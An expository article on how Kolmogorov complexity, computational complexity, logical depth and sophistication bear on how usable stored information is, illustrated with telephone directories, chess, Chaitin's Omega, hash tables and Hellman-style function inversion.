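# Kolmogorov complexity and computational complexity as measures of how usable stored information is to a bounded agent

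## How much a record contains and how much work it takes to use

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The computational complexity of a problem is how quickly the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. Both help describe how useful a stored record is to a bounded agent, which has limited time and memory. A record can contain the answer to a question even when extracting that answer takes more time or memory than the agent has.

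In a telephone directory with one million entries sorted by name, a reader can find a subscriber's number in about 20 comparisons. The reader opens the directory in the middle, sees whether the name comes earlier or later, discards the wrong half and repeats, and twenty halvings reduce a million entries to one. Finding out whose number it is takes much longer. Alphabetical order doesn't show where a number is, so the reader has to go through the entries until it turns up, which takes about 500,000 reads on average. If the same entries are sorted by number, finding a number's owner takes about 20 comparisons and finding a person's number takes about 500,000 reads. The publisher of one such directory, San Francisco's *Numerical Telephone Directory*, recommended it to estate agents and used car dealers who wanted to "decode" the bare numbers in classified advertisements.

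The two directories contain the same entries. A program of a few lines can turn either one into the other by sorting on the other column, with a rule for ordering subscribers who share a name.

A *store* is a record, and a *reader* is an agent or program that looks for an answer in it. The reader gets the answer by running a program, its *decoder*, and the time and memory this takes are the *extraction work*. The cognitive scientists Larkin and Simon (1987) distinguished two kinds of equivalence in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is just as quick and easy to infer from the other. The two directories are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

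### Information about a source

The usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another is *mutual information*, which comes from information theory, the field Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X), the entropy of X, is roughly the average number of bits the best code needs to record the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average number that someone who already knows Y still needs.

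Mann (2024), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, gives a one-bit example. A light shows green when a fair coin lands heads and red when it lands tails. Before anyone looks at the light, the outcome is uncertain by one bit. Afterwards no uncertainty remains, so the light carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about the coin. A light that changed colour independently of the coin would carry 0 bits.

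A printer could be added that senses the light, has no other contact with the coin, and prints the name of the colour on a slip of paper. If it prints the wrong colour one time in ten, the slip carries about 0.53 bits about the coin, and no later processing of the slip alone can restore the full bit. A perfect printer would preserve the whole bit but could not add to it. In general, if Z comes from Y by a process with no other access to X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the *data-processing inequality*. To see why it holds, note that Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about X as Y does alone, because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. They also carry at least as much as Z alone, so Z cannot carry more than Y.

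Sorting is a kind of processing, so the inequality applies to the directories. Re-sorting by number cannot increase the information that the directory carries about the city's subscribers, and it cannot reduce that information either, since anyone can sort the list back. The mutual information is therefore the same for both orders, but finding out who has a given number takes 20 comparisons after re-sorting instead of half a million reads.

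Encryption is a much more extreme case. In public-key encryption, anyone can encode a message with a published key, but decoding it requires a private one. Teixeira, Matos and colleagues (2009), in *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information*, point out that the public key and the encrypted message together contain all the Shannon information about the original text. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could try private keys until one worked, while a real eavesdropper gets nothing. Entropy is the same in both cases because its formulas contain no term for computing time.

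### The length of the shortest description

Mutual information also requires a probability distribution over what might have happened, and a single finished record does not come with one. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, first published in Russian in 1965), Kolmogorov asked what it could mean to say how much information *War and Peace* contains. An answer based on probability would require placing the novel in a set of possible novels and assigning each a probability, which he thought doubtful. He proposed measuring an individual object by the programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently reached the same idea in the 1960s.

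The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a short loop can print. The only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write. A similarly short program can output the first million digits of π. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length n can have a program that short. With k = 10, this is fewer than one string in a thousand. A string with no program much shorter than itself is random in Kolmogorov's sense.

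"Descriptive complexity" here means description length. It is unrelated to the branch of mathematical logic of the same name, which classifies problems by the logical language needed to state them. "Algorithmic complexity" is more confusing because, as Mann notes, writers have used it both for K and for the resources an algorithm needs to run.

*Conditional Kolmogorov complexity*, K(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. An example of Kolmogorov's shows that K(y|x) and K(x|y) can be very different. Take a long table x of random decimal digits, and make a new table y by replacing each digit with the last digit of its square, so that 3 becomes 9. A short program can compute y from x, so K(y|x) is close to zero however long the table is. Recovering x from y takes an extra 0.8 bits per digit on average, because eight of the ten digits share their result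 with one other digit. A 9 in y, for example, could have come from a 3 or a 7. For a million digits, K(x|y) is about 800,000 bits.

The directories have no such asymmetry, because a fixed sorting program of some length c computes each from the other. K(by number | by name) and K(by name | by number) are therefore both at most about c. The directories' plain complexities also differ by at most about c, because adding the sorting step to the shortest program for one directory gives a program for the other. The length c is the same whether the directory has a thousand entries or a billion.

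A third version of the directory lists the entries in random order. For almost every such order, the Kolmogorov complexity rises by about 18.5 million bits, because a program must now specify which of the million-factorial possible orders was used. Yet this directory is the worst of the three to use, because every question, whether it starts from a name or from a number, needs a scan.

Because K counts the bits of a program, it depends on the programming language, but only within limits. By the *invariance theorem*, for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant C such that the two values of K(x) differ by at most C for every string x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with a compiler. A Java compiler written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for x, is a LISP program for x. Switching from Java to LISP therefore adds at most the length of the compiler, which does not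 depend on x. Because the constant can be large relative to a short string's complexity, a statement such as "this string has complexity 37" means very little, and the theory applies properly only to long strings or to growing families of them. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable choices of language would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for a novel or a telephone directory.

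No program can compute K for arbitrary strings. Suppose one could. Then a search program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first string whose complexity is at least m. The search program consists of a fixed part, c bits long, plus the number m, which takes at most about 2 log m bits to write. It therefore describes the string in at most about 2 log m + c bits, even though the string has no description shorter than m bits. For large m this is a contradiction. Upper bounds on K are easy to get, since a file compressed with an ordinary tool such as gzip, together with the decompressor, is a program for the original. But there is no general method for telling how far such a bound is above the true value.

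K does not account for running time. Kolmogorov conceded in the conclusion of the same paper that some objects have very short programs which restore them only through "computations of a thoroughly unreal duration". He intended to study how program length depends on the permitted difficulty of the computation, but according to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), he published no further papers on time-bounded complexity, and others took it up.

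### Time, memory and growth

Computational complexity theory measures the work that K leaves out. It counts *time* in elementary steps and *space* in memory cells, so the figures do not depend on the speed of a particular machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the convention of taking the worst case over all inputs of size n and asking how it grows with n, ignoring constant factors. If the directory doubles to two million entries, looking up a name takes one more comparison, while finding the owner of a number takes half a million more reads on average and a million more in the worst case. The time to look up a name grows with the logarithm of n, and the time to find a number's owner grows in proportion to n.

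The most important distinction in the theory is between polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. At n = 60, a procedure that takes n² steps finishes in 3,600 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs more than 10^18. At a billion steps a second, the exponential procedure would run for about 36 years, and adding 1 to n would double that time.

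These figures can describe either an algorithm or a problem. The work a problem requires is the work done by the most efficient algorithm that solves it. For example, trial division tests whether a number is prime by checking every possible divisor up to its square root. A number of 200 binary digits needs up to 2^100 divisions, which at a billion a second would take thousands of times the age of the universe. Anyone who knew only trial division might have judged the problem infeasible, but in 2004 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a test that runs in polynomial time, so the problem had been feasible all along. A single algorithm is enough to set an upper limit on a problem's difficulty, but setting a lower limit requires an argument about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

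It is easy to show that any correct method of searching a directory sorted by name for a given number must read nearly all the entries in the worst case. The number could be in any entry the reader has not checked, and the alphabetical order does not rule any of them out.

A reader with many numbers to trace can instead re-sort the directory by number first. Sorting a million entries takes about 20 million comparisons, as much work as roughly forty scans, and enough memory for a second copy. Re-sorting therefore saves work after about forty lookups. K(by number | by name) does not reflect this tradeoff because it measures only program length, and the sorting program is a few lines long however long it takes to run.

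### Fixing the store, the questions and the reader

Kolmogorov complexity and computational complexity apply to different types of things, so it is a mistake to describe a single record as having low Kolmogorov complexity and high computational complexity. Mann observes that Kolmogorov complexity is a property of mathematical objects, while computational complexity is a property of problems or algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like the field generally, treats a problem as an infinite set of instances.

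Computational complexity is defined over infinite sets of questions because any single question has a trivial solution. For "whose number is 555-0142?", a program can print the right name immediately, without looking anything up. Somebody has to know the name to write that program, but running time does not include the work of learning it. A long enough table of answers does the same for any finite list of questions. A problem can be difficult in the theorist's sense only when one program has to work for directories of every size.

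A fair comparison has to fix a store, a set of questions and a reader. For example, the store could be a list of n names and phone numbers sorted by name, and the questions could all be of the form "whose number is this?". The reader is a program that can open the list at any entry and hold a few entries in memory. Finding an answer then takes about n/2 reads on average. K(store), the Kolmogorov complexity of the list, depends only on the list. Even the conditional complexity of the answer, given the store and the question, is no more than a small constant whether the list is sorted by name or by number, since the same short search program finds the answer in both cases.

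How much work a record takes to use depends on the reader as well as the record. Twenty comparisons are enough to find a name only if the reader can jump to the middle of the list. A machine that has to go through the entries in sequence, as on a tape, gets almost no benefit from alphabetical order. Larkin and Simon note that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will have great difficulty with Russian transcribed into the Roman alphabet. A short table of letters converts one alphabet to the other, so K barely changes, but the reader's practised habits no longer apply. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, concludes from Simon's work that representations can be compared only together with particular ways of using them.

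Waszek's own example also shows that the border between store and reader is partly a matter of choice. A university keeps its student files in a basement, shelved by student number, but the administration upstairs wants to request them by name. The archivists can reshelve everything, or they can leave the files alone and keep an alphabetical index that gives each student's number. The two arrangements look the same to the administration. The index can be counted as part of the store or as something the archivists bring to it, and on the second view the files are still badly arranged for finding names. In the extreme case, a reader could carry the complete reverse directory inside its own decoder and name the owner of any number at once without opening the store. Counting only time and memory would credit the store with answers that the decoder supplied, so the decoder's length has to be counted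 too.

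## Short descriptions that take very long to unpack

A store with low Kolmogorov complexity (K) can require little or much extraction work, and so can a store with high K. In the table below, K is low if it stays constant as n grows, and high if it grows at least in proportion to n.

| K | Reading | Store | Question | Work to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cheap | The rules of nim | Does the player to move win from this position, whose heap sizes take n binary digits to write? | In proportion to n |
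| Low | Costly | The rules of chess on an n-by-n board | Can White force a win from this position? | Exponential |
| High | Cheap | A telephone directory of n entries, sorted by name | What is this person's number? | About log n comparisons |
| High | Costly | The first n bits of Chaitin's Omega | Does this program of up to n bits ever halt? | More than any computable function of n |

In nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and count the 1s in each column. With correct play, the player to move loses if every count is even and wins otherwise. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110. Each column has two 1s, so the player to move loses. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel uses nim to argue that having many possible moves is not what makes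 chess hard, contrary to the usual explanation. Nim games of moderate size have even more possible moves, yet the column count still gives the winner at once.

### Chess on a board of any size

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine whether White can force a win from any given position. In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no program can work this out quickly on boards of every size. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, each side in their version has one king, and the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board. The question concerns an arbitrary position, not the usual opening one. *Regular Boardgames* (2017) adds that castling and en passant play no part.

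Exponential time is enough to find every position from which White can force checkmate. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so an n-by-n board has at most 13^(n²) arrangements. A program can list them all, mark those where White has given checkmate, and work backwards, marking each position from which White can move to a marked one or every move open to Black leads to a marked one. The upper bound on the number of arrangements is about 10^71 for n = 8 and 10^285 for n = 16.

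To show that exponential time is also necessary, the proof starts from a problem designed to require it. The problem is to decide whether a program m bits long answers "yes" within 2^m steps when its input is its own text. Running the program for 2^m steps gives the answer. If a program A could always give the answer in far fewer steps, a program B could pass its input to A and return the opposite of A's answer. B would be nearly as fast as A, so on its own text it would finish well within the limit (adding idle text to B makes m as large as necessary). If A answers "yes" about B, then B returns "no". If A answers "no", then B returns "yes" within the limit. A is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

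The rest of the proof translates this problem into chess. In 1979 Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra showed how to turn any exponential-time computation into a position in a game about logical formulas. Each player has a set of true-or-false variables, must change exactly one of them per turn, and loses if the change makes a certain formula true. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines how Fraenkel and Lichtenstein turned this game into chess. A small group of pieces acts as a switch for each variable, and White can force a win exactly when the first player can win the formula game. Both translations are fast, so a fast program for chess would give a fast program for the original problem. The translations make the question longer, so the lower limit for chess is 2 raised to some fixed, possibly fractional, power of n, which still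 grows faster than every polynomial.

Unlike many results about hard problems, the chess result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, the unproved assumption that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve. The argument about A and B rules out a fast program directly. But Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, the length of a game grows only polynomially with the board, so a program can search every line of play in polynomial memory. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial memory needs more than polynomial time. The theorem also doesn't apply to the ordinary 8-by-8 board, for which a large enough table could list every answer.

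The rules can be much simpler than those of chess. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describes Linear Chess, which is played on a single row of squares with one side's pieces all to the left of the other's. Pieces fight only where the two sides meet, and a short table lists which piece may replace a loser. Deciding who wins takes exponential time. The proof again translates an artificial game, built to be hard, into this one.

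A single string can also have a short description that takes very long to unpack. Semenov and colleagues show that for any computable time limit t(n), there is an n-bit string with K of only about log n that no program shorter than n bits can print within t(n) steps. Such a string can be found by running every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps and taking the first n-bit string that none of them has printed. One always exists because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter programs. The search program is short because the only part of it that grows is the number n, but it can take about 2^n times t(n) steps to run. This construction supports Kolmogorov's remark about short programs that need unrealistically long computations.

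Factoring gives a more natural but less certain example. In 1979 Leonard Adleman pointed to the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1, which is easy to describe but took a great deal of work to find. A laptop can now find it in about a second. Much encryption relies on factoring being slow, but nobody has proved that it has to be.

### Chaitin's Omega and the halting table

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. The answers would be valuable. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

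*Omega*, a number that Gregory Chaitin defined in the 1970s, stores answers to the halting problem in very few bits. Its definition uses a computer that reads a program one bit at a time and can tell where the program ends, so no complete program is the beginning of another. If the bits come from tossing a fair coin, any particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Omega is the probability that the computer halts:

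Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt.

A toy computer has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111. Programs 0, 10 and 111 halt, and 110 runs forever. Omega is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, or 0.111 in binary.

Suppose a reader has the three bits 111 but does not know which programs halt. It runs all four programs, one step of each in turn, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. If 0 halts after 4 steps, 10 after 90 and 111 after 5,000, the total in binary goes to 0.100, then 0.110, then 0.111. The total now equals the stored number, so the reader can stop and conclude that 110 never halts, because if it did, it would add another 0.001 and Omega would be 1, which the stored bits rule out.

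The same procedure works on a real computer, which has infinitely many possible programs, if the reader keeps starting new ones as it goes. Ω_n is the number formed by the first n bits of Ω. The remaining bits add less than 2^(−n), so Ω is less than Ω_n + 2^(−n). Once the running total reaches Ω_n, another halting program of n bits or fewer would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω, so no other program that short can halt. With only the first two bits, 11, the toy reader could stop after 90 steps, knowing whether 0 and 10 halt but not whether 111 does.

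The reader stops only after every program of up to n bits that ever halts has halted, so the wait is at least as long as the longest of those runs. For large n, this is longer than any computable function of n. For example, a program can compute 2^(2^n), count up to it and halt. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes at most about 2 log n bits, so for large n it is shorter than n bits and the reader has to wait for it. The same argument applies to any other computable function of n.

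The *busy beaver function*, B(n), is the longest finite running time of any program of up to n bits. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, shows that the wait, in rounds of the parallel run, is between B(n) and B(n + K(n) + c) for some constant c. The upper bound holds because a program that contains the first n bits of Omega can carry out the whole procedure and then halt.

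A halting table stores the answers explicitly. It has one bit for every string of up to n bits, 1 if the string is a program that halts and 0 if it isn't. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1 bits. For the toy computer and n = 3, the table is 010001000000001. To look up a string, the reader puts a 1 in front of it and reads the result as a position in binary. The program 110 becomes 1110, or 14, and the fourteenth bit is 0. At n = 30 the table takes about two billion bits, while Omega takes 30.

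The table is highly redundant. Bédard notes that the number of halting programs is enough to reconstruct it. A reader who knows that three of the toy programs halt can run them all and stop once three have halted. The first n bits of Omega can't be compressed much, though. From those bits a reader can recover the table, run every halting program of up to n bits, and print the first string that none of them outputs. That string has complexity greater than n, but if the bits of Omega had a description much shorter than n bits, the string would have one too. The same argument shows that the table can't be compressed to much less than n bits.

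Ω_n and the halting table both have Kolmogorov complexity of about n, and a short fixed program turns Ω_n into the table. A reader with the table can answer a halting question in one lookup, but no computable function of n bounds how long a reader with only Ω_n must wait.

### Logical depth

Whoever made the halting table had to do the long computation that a reader of Omega still has to do. *Logical depth* measures this kind of computational work that has gone into an object. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, conceived it in the 1970s, and in *Complexity in the Universe* he describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history.

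The obvious definition would be the running time of the object's shortest program, but this can change enormously for a trivial reason. Suppose the shortest program for a certain 1,000-bit string has 990 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while a 1,010-bit program simply prints the string. The slow program is only 20 bits shorter, which is weak evidence that the string came from a long computation. The definition therefore includes a *significance parameter* c, and takes the fastest program within c bits of the shortest:

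depth_c(x) = min { running time of p : p outputs x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The string in the example has a depth of a trillion steps at c = 0 and about a thousand steps at c = 20.

Bennett also gives a version based on probability. An object is t-deep with b bits of confidence if programs that finish within t steps account for less than 2^(−b) of the probability that a random program produces it. With b = 20, the chance that the object was produced within t steps is lower than the chance of twenty tails in a row from a fair coin. A depth means little unless the significance level b is also given. In *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013), Antunes, Souto and colleagues construct strings for which raising b by one bit, at the right value, takes the depths from incomputable to computable.

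A string of ten thousand 1s is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is incompressible, so a program that contains the string and prints it is already close to the shortest. That program also runs fast, so the random string is shallow too. The first n bits of Omega are also incompressible, so they are as shallow as coin tosses.

The halting table is deep because any program that produces it within a computable time limit has to be very long. Suppose we run every program of up to L bits for the permitted time and collect the outputs as candidate tables. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) candidates, and we can rule them all out with a series of L + 1 small programs. The first program computes the candidates and looks up its own entry in each. It halts if at least half of them have a 0 there, and otherwise runs forever, so at least half of the candidates are wrong about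 it. Each later program does the same to the candidates that are left. After L + 1 programs none are left, so the true table was not among them. Each small program only has to contain n and its own place in the series, so for large n it fits into n bits even when L is 2^(n/4). A program that produces the table within the time limit therefore needs more than 2^(n/4) bits, while the shortest program with no time limit needs about n.

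An object can be old without being deep. Isotopes in an old rock show when it solidified, but Bennett would not call the rock deep if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. No general method can compute depth, because a string that looks random may be the output of a short program that nobody has run for long enough.

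According to Bennett's *slow-growth law*, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. If x has a plausible quick origin and a short, fast program turns x into y, running the two in sequence gives y a plausible quick origin too. The exact theorem allows some slack because running times vary polynomially between computers. Turning Omega into the halting table is consistent with the law because that process is very slow.

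However, two shallow objects can be deep together. Bennett takes a deep string x and a random string r of the same length, and makes y by flipping each bit of x where r has a 1. With high probability, r and y are each random and therefore shallow. But flipping the same bits of y back recovers x, so the pair is deep.

In *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz call an infinite sequence weakly useful if a reader with access to it can compute a non-negligible share of all decidable sequences within a single computable time limit. They prove that every weakly useful sequence is deep, so a random sequence is never useful in this sense. Without the time limit, Omega would count as extremely useful. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser (2007) prove a similar result for a polynomial-time version of depth.

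### Structure and the work of answering

*Sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel proposed in the 1980s, measures how much of an object's shortest description is structure rather than incidental detail. It divides the description of x into a program p that halts on every input and an input d from which p produces x. The combined length of p and d must be within c bits of K(x). The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such p.

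For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads two times in three, the program p can list all sequences with the right number of heads, and d can give the position of the actual sequence in that list. p takes a few dozen bits beyond a fixed routine, and d takes about 918,000 bits, so the sequence has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication. In the halting table, almost all of the n or so bits are in p, because a much shorter program that halts on every input could not run long enough to produce the table.

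Sophistication is measured in bits and depth in steps, but the two are closely related. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens et al., 2013) shows that a string with a depth of about B(k) has a sophistication of about k, up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Sophistication also depends heavily on c, and for some strings a small increase in c reduces it by three quarters of the string's length. Koppel's definition doesn't limit how long p may run, but epiplexity, a measure from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026), does.

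Neither measure tells us how long it takes to answer a question from a store, since neither is defined relative to a question. The halting table's depth exceeds any computable function of n, yet using it takes one lookup, while the first n bits of Omega are shallow but take longer to use than any computable function of n. The two telephone directories have nearly the same depth, because a short program can quickly sort either into the other, but each is slow to use for questions that can be answered quickly with the other.

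## How the form of storage sets the cost of a lookup

Sorting a directory by name reduces the work of finding a subscriber to about log n comparisons. To find out whether another arrangement could do better, theorists need a measure of work that applies to every possible arrangement and reader. In the *cell-probe model*, the store is a row of numbered memory cells, and work is the number of cells the reader looks at, or *probes*, regardless of how much it calculates. The reader chooses each cell based on the question and what it found in earlier cells.

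Because the model does not count calculation, it is a poor guide to the speed of a real lookup but a very good source of lower limits. If a lookup needs ten probes even with unlimited calculation, no processor can do it in nine. The proofs of these limits also don't rely on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

### Sorted and hashed tables

*Should Tables Be Sorted?* (Yao, 1981) considers the problem of checking whether a given key is in a table. The table holds n of m possible keys, one per cell. If the keys are sorted, binary search needs at most log₂(n + 1) probes, rounded up, or 20 for a million keys.

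Sorting a table doesn't always give the fastest lookup. Suppose a table holds two of the keys 1, 2 and 3. In sorted order, the possible tables are 1 2, 1 3 and 2 3. A reader looking for key 2 who finds a 1 in the first cell still has to check the second. But if the builder stores keys 1 and 3 as 3 1, each possible table starts with a different key, so reading the first cell is enough to tell which two keys the table holds.

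With four possible keys this no longer works. However the builder arranges the six possible pairs, some three keys always have pairs that follow a consistent ranking. For those keys the table is equivalent to a sorted one, so the reader needs two probes. Yao proved that the same thing happens for every n once m is large enough. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem to find a group of 2n − 1 keys such that the table arranges any n of them in the same pattern. Within that group, the reader can do no better than binary search.

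This result assumes that the cells hold only the stored keys and a fixed supply of pointers. Yao found that adding one cell that can hold any number from 1 to m cuts the search to two probes when m is very large. The extra cell holds the number of a rule that assigns positions to keys, chosen so that the n stored keys get n different positions. The reader looks up the rule, works out where its key would be, and checks that cell. Yao's proof applies when m is at least 2^(16n²), so a table of ten keys would need keys at least 1,600 bits long.

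A *hash function* is a rule that turns a key into a position. Fredman, Komlós and Szemerédi (1984), in *Storing a Sparse Table with O(1) Worst Case Access Time*, made the idea work for keys of any length. In the basic version of their method, a first hash function spreads a million keys over a million buckets. A bucket that receives b keys gets b² cells and a second hash function that must send each key to a different cell. With that much room, more than half of all random functions succeed, so the builder soon finds one. Most buckets receive very few keys, and the squares add up to only about two million cells. To look up a key, the reader computes its bucket, reads which function belongs to that bucket, and probes one more cell. This takes the same number of probes for a thousand keys as for a billion, and a refined version needs only slightly more than n cells for n keys. However, a hashed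 directory does not help the reader find the next name in the alphabet.

Hashing also depends on calculations that the cell-probe model doesn't count. *Tables should be sorted (on random access machines)* considers a reader that can add, subtract, multiply, compare and follow addresses. Common hash functions take the remainder after a division, which this reader can't do directly. Unless the table has nearly as many cells as there are possible keys, lookups take on the order of log n steps in the worst case, and a sorted table with binary search is the best choice after all.

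### Nearly full hash tables

Many practical hash tables keep all their keys in one array and give each key its own list of slots to try. A new key goes into a free slot on its list, and a reader later tries the slots in the same order until it finds the key. Free slots waste memory, but insertion slows down as they run out. If a fraction δ of the slots is free and the lists are random, a new key needs about 1/δ tries. In a table that is 99% full, inserting a key takes about 100 tries, and so does every later lookup of that key. The average lookup over all the keys takes under five tries, because most keys were inserted when the table was emptier.

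Yao proved in 1985 that the average number of tries is at least on the order of log(1/δ) if each key takes the first free slot on its list. He also conjectured that some keys must need about 1/δ tries under this rule. Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* with funnel hashing, in which the expected number of tries for any key is at most on the order of log²(1/δ). Their other method, elastic hashing, does not always use the first free slot. It reduces the average to a constant and the expected number for the worst-placed key to the order of log(1/δ). If one slot in a million is free, 1/δ is a million, log²(1/δ) is about 400 and log(1/δ) is about 20, before constant factors. They also proved that neither worst-key bound can be improved for its type of table if keys stay where they are first put.

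Elastic hashing divides the array into sections, each half the size of the one before. When the first section is nearly full, an insertion checks a number of slots there and, if all are taken, puts the key in the second section, which still has plenty of room. The key's list of slots to check mixes the sections, so its first few slots in the second section come early in the list. A lookup therefore finds the key after a few tries, even if the insertion took many more.

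If keys can move after insertion, the time bound no longer needs even a logarithm. Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Incremental Open Addressing Has No Time-Space Tradeoff*, describe a table in which every insertion and every lookup takes constant expected time, even when the array is completely full. The hardest case is a search for a missing key, because without free slots a reader has no obvious sign of when to stop. They encode this information in the order of the keys. An insertion can swap two keys so that one with an unusual hash value sits in a certain slot, and a reader who finds it there can infer how much further to look. This takes no extra space. The order of a million different keys can carry about 18.5 million bits, the same number that the randomly ordered directory wasted.

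The constant time holds only for a table of fixed size that never deletes anything. If a table grows with its contents while staying nearly full, and lookups are kept fast, the average time per operation is at least on the order of log log(1/δ), where δ is the fraction of slots that are free. When one slot in a million is free, log log(1/δ) is between 4 and 5.

### Trading space for time when inverting a function

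Finding a phone number's owner in a directory sorted by name means running a function backwards. In the general problem, *function inversion*, a reader can quickly compute a function f on the numbers from 1 to N and wants to find an x with f(x) = y for a given y. Without precomputed data, the reader may have to try all N inputs. A complete reverse table gives the answer in one lookup but needs N entries.

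If f is a permutation, so that every output comes from exactly one input, a much smaller table is enough. For example, let f multiply a number from 1 to 10 by 7 and take the remainder after division by 11. Applying f over and over gives the cycle 1, 7, 5, 2, 3, 10, 4, 6, 9, 8 and then 1 again. The table holds two checkpoints, 1 and 10, which are five steps apart, each with a pointer back to the other. To find which number f sends to 6, the reader moves forward from 6 through 9 and 8 to the checkpoint 1. It jumps back to the previous checkpoint, 10, and moves forward again, to 4 and then 6. The answer is 4, and the search took five evaluations of f, the distance between checkpoints. (This f is easy to invert by algebra, but the method works without knowing anything about how f is built.)

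With checkpoints T steps apart, the table has about N/T entries and a search takes about T steps, so space times time is about N. For N = 2^40 (roughly a trillion), a table of 2^20 entries (about a million) lets the reader invert f in about 2^20 steps. Belohorec's *The Function-Inversion Problem* gives the exact storage requirement in bits, which comes to about 11 megabytes here. The complete reverse table would take more than 5 terabytes. In 1990 Yao proved that no method that learns about f only by evaluating it can substantially improve on this tradeoff between space and time.

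Most functions are not permutations. Two inputs can have the same output, so paths merge, and a path that starts at y may never return to it. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a method that does not need the path to return. A *chain* starts at a random input, applies f, scrambles the result to get the next input, and continues for t steps. The table keeps only the start and end of each chain. Given y, the reader scrambles it and continues as if in the middle of a chain, checking at each step for a stored end. When the reader reaches one, it goes back to the start of that chain and runs forward until it meets an input whose output is y.

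Once two chains in a table meet, they stay together, and the rest of the second one is wasted. A table of m chains covers about mt inputs, so a new chain of t steps has a chance of roughly mt²/N of running into an old one. Hellman therefore stops adding chains when mt² reaches N, and makes t such tables, each with its own way of scrambling. Together they cover most of the inputs. The total space S is mt entries, and a search takes t steps in each of t tables, so the time T is t². It follows that

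S²T = (mt)² · t² = (mt²)² = N².

For N = 2^40, S and T can both be about 107 million. With a table of 2^20 entries, which was enough for a permutation, T would rise to 2^40, no better than trying every input. Hellman's analysis is for random functions. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor later extended the method to every function, but with a worse trade-off. *Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) gives it as S³T ≈ N³, so for N = 2^40, equal S and T would each be about a billion.

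None of these figures includes the work of making the table. That typically takes about N steps, as many as one complete search, and *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019) notes that this work is usually justified by spreading it over many inversions. An ordinary search succeeds after N/2 steps on average, so making the table saves work overall after two or three uses. A table also lets an attacker do the slow part before seeing the target. Password crackers use a variant of Hellman's method called rainbow tables. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) points out that this is one reason websites now routinely add random characters, called salt, to each password before applying f. Salt leaves a table made in advance of little use.

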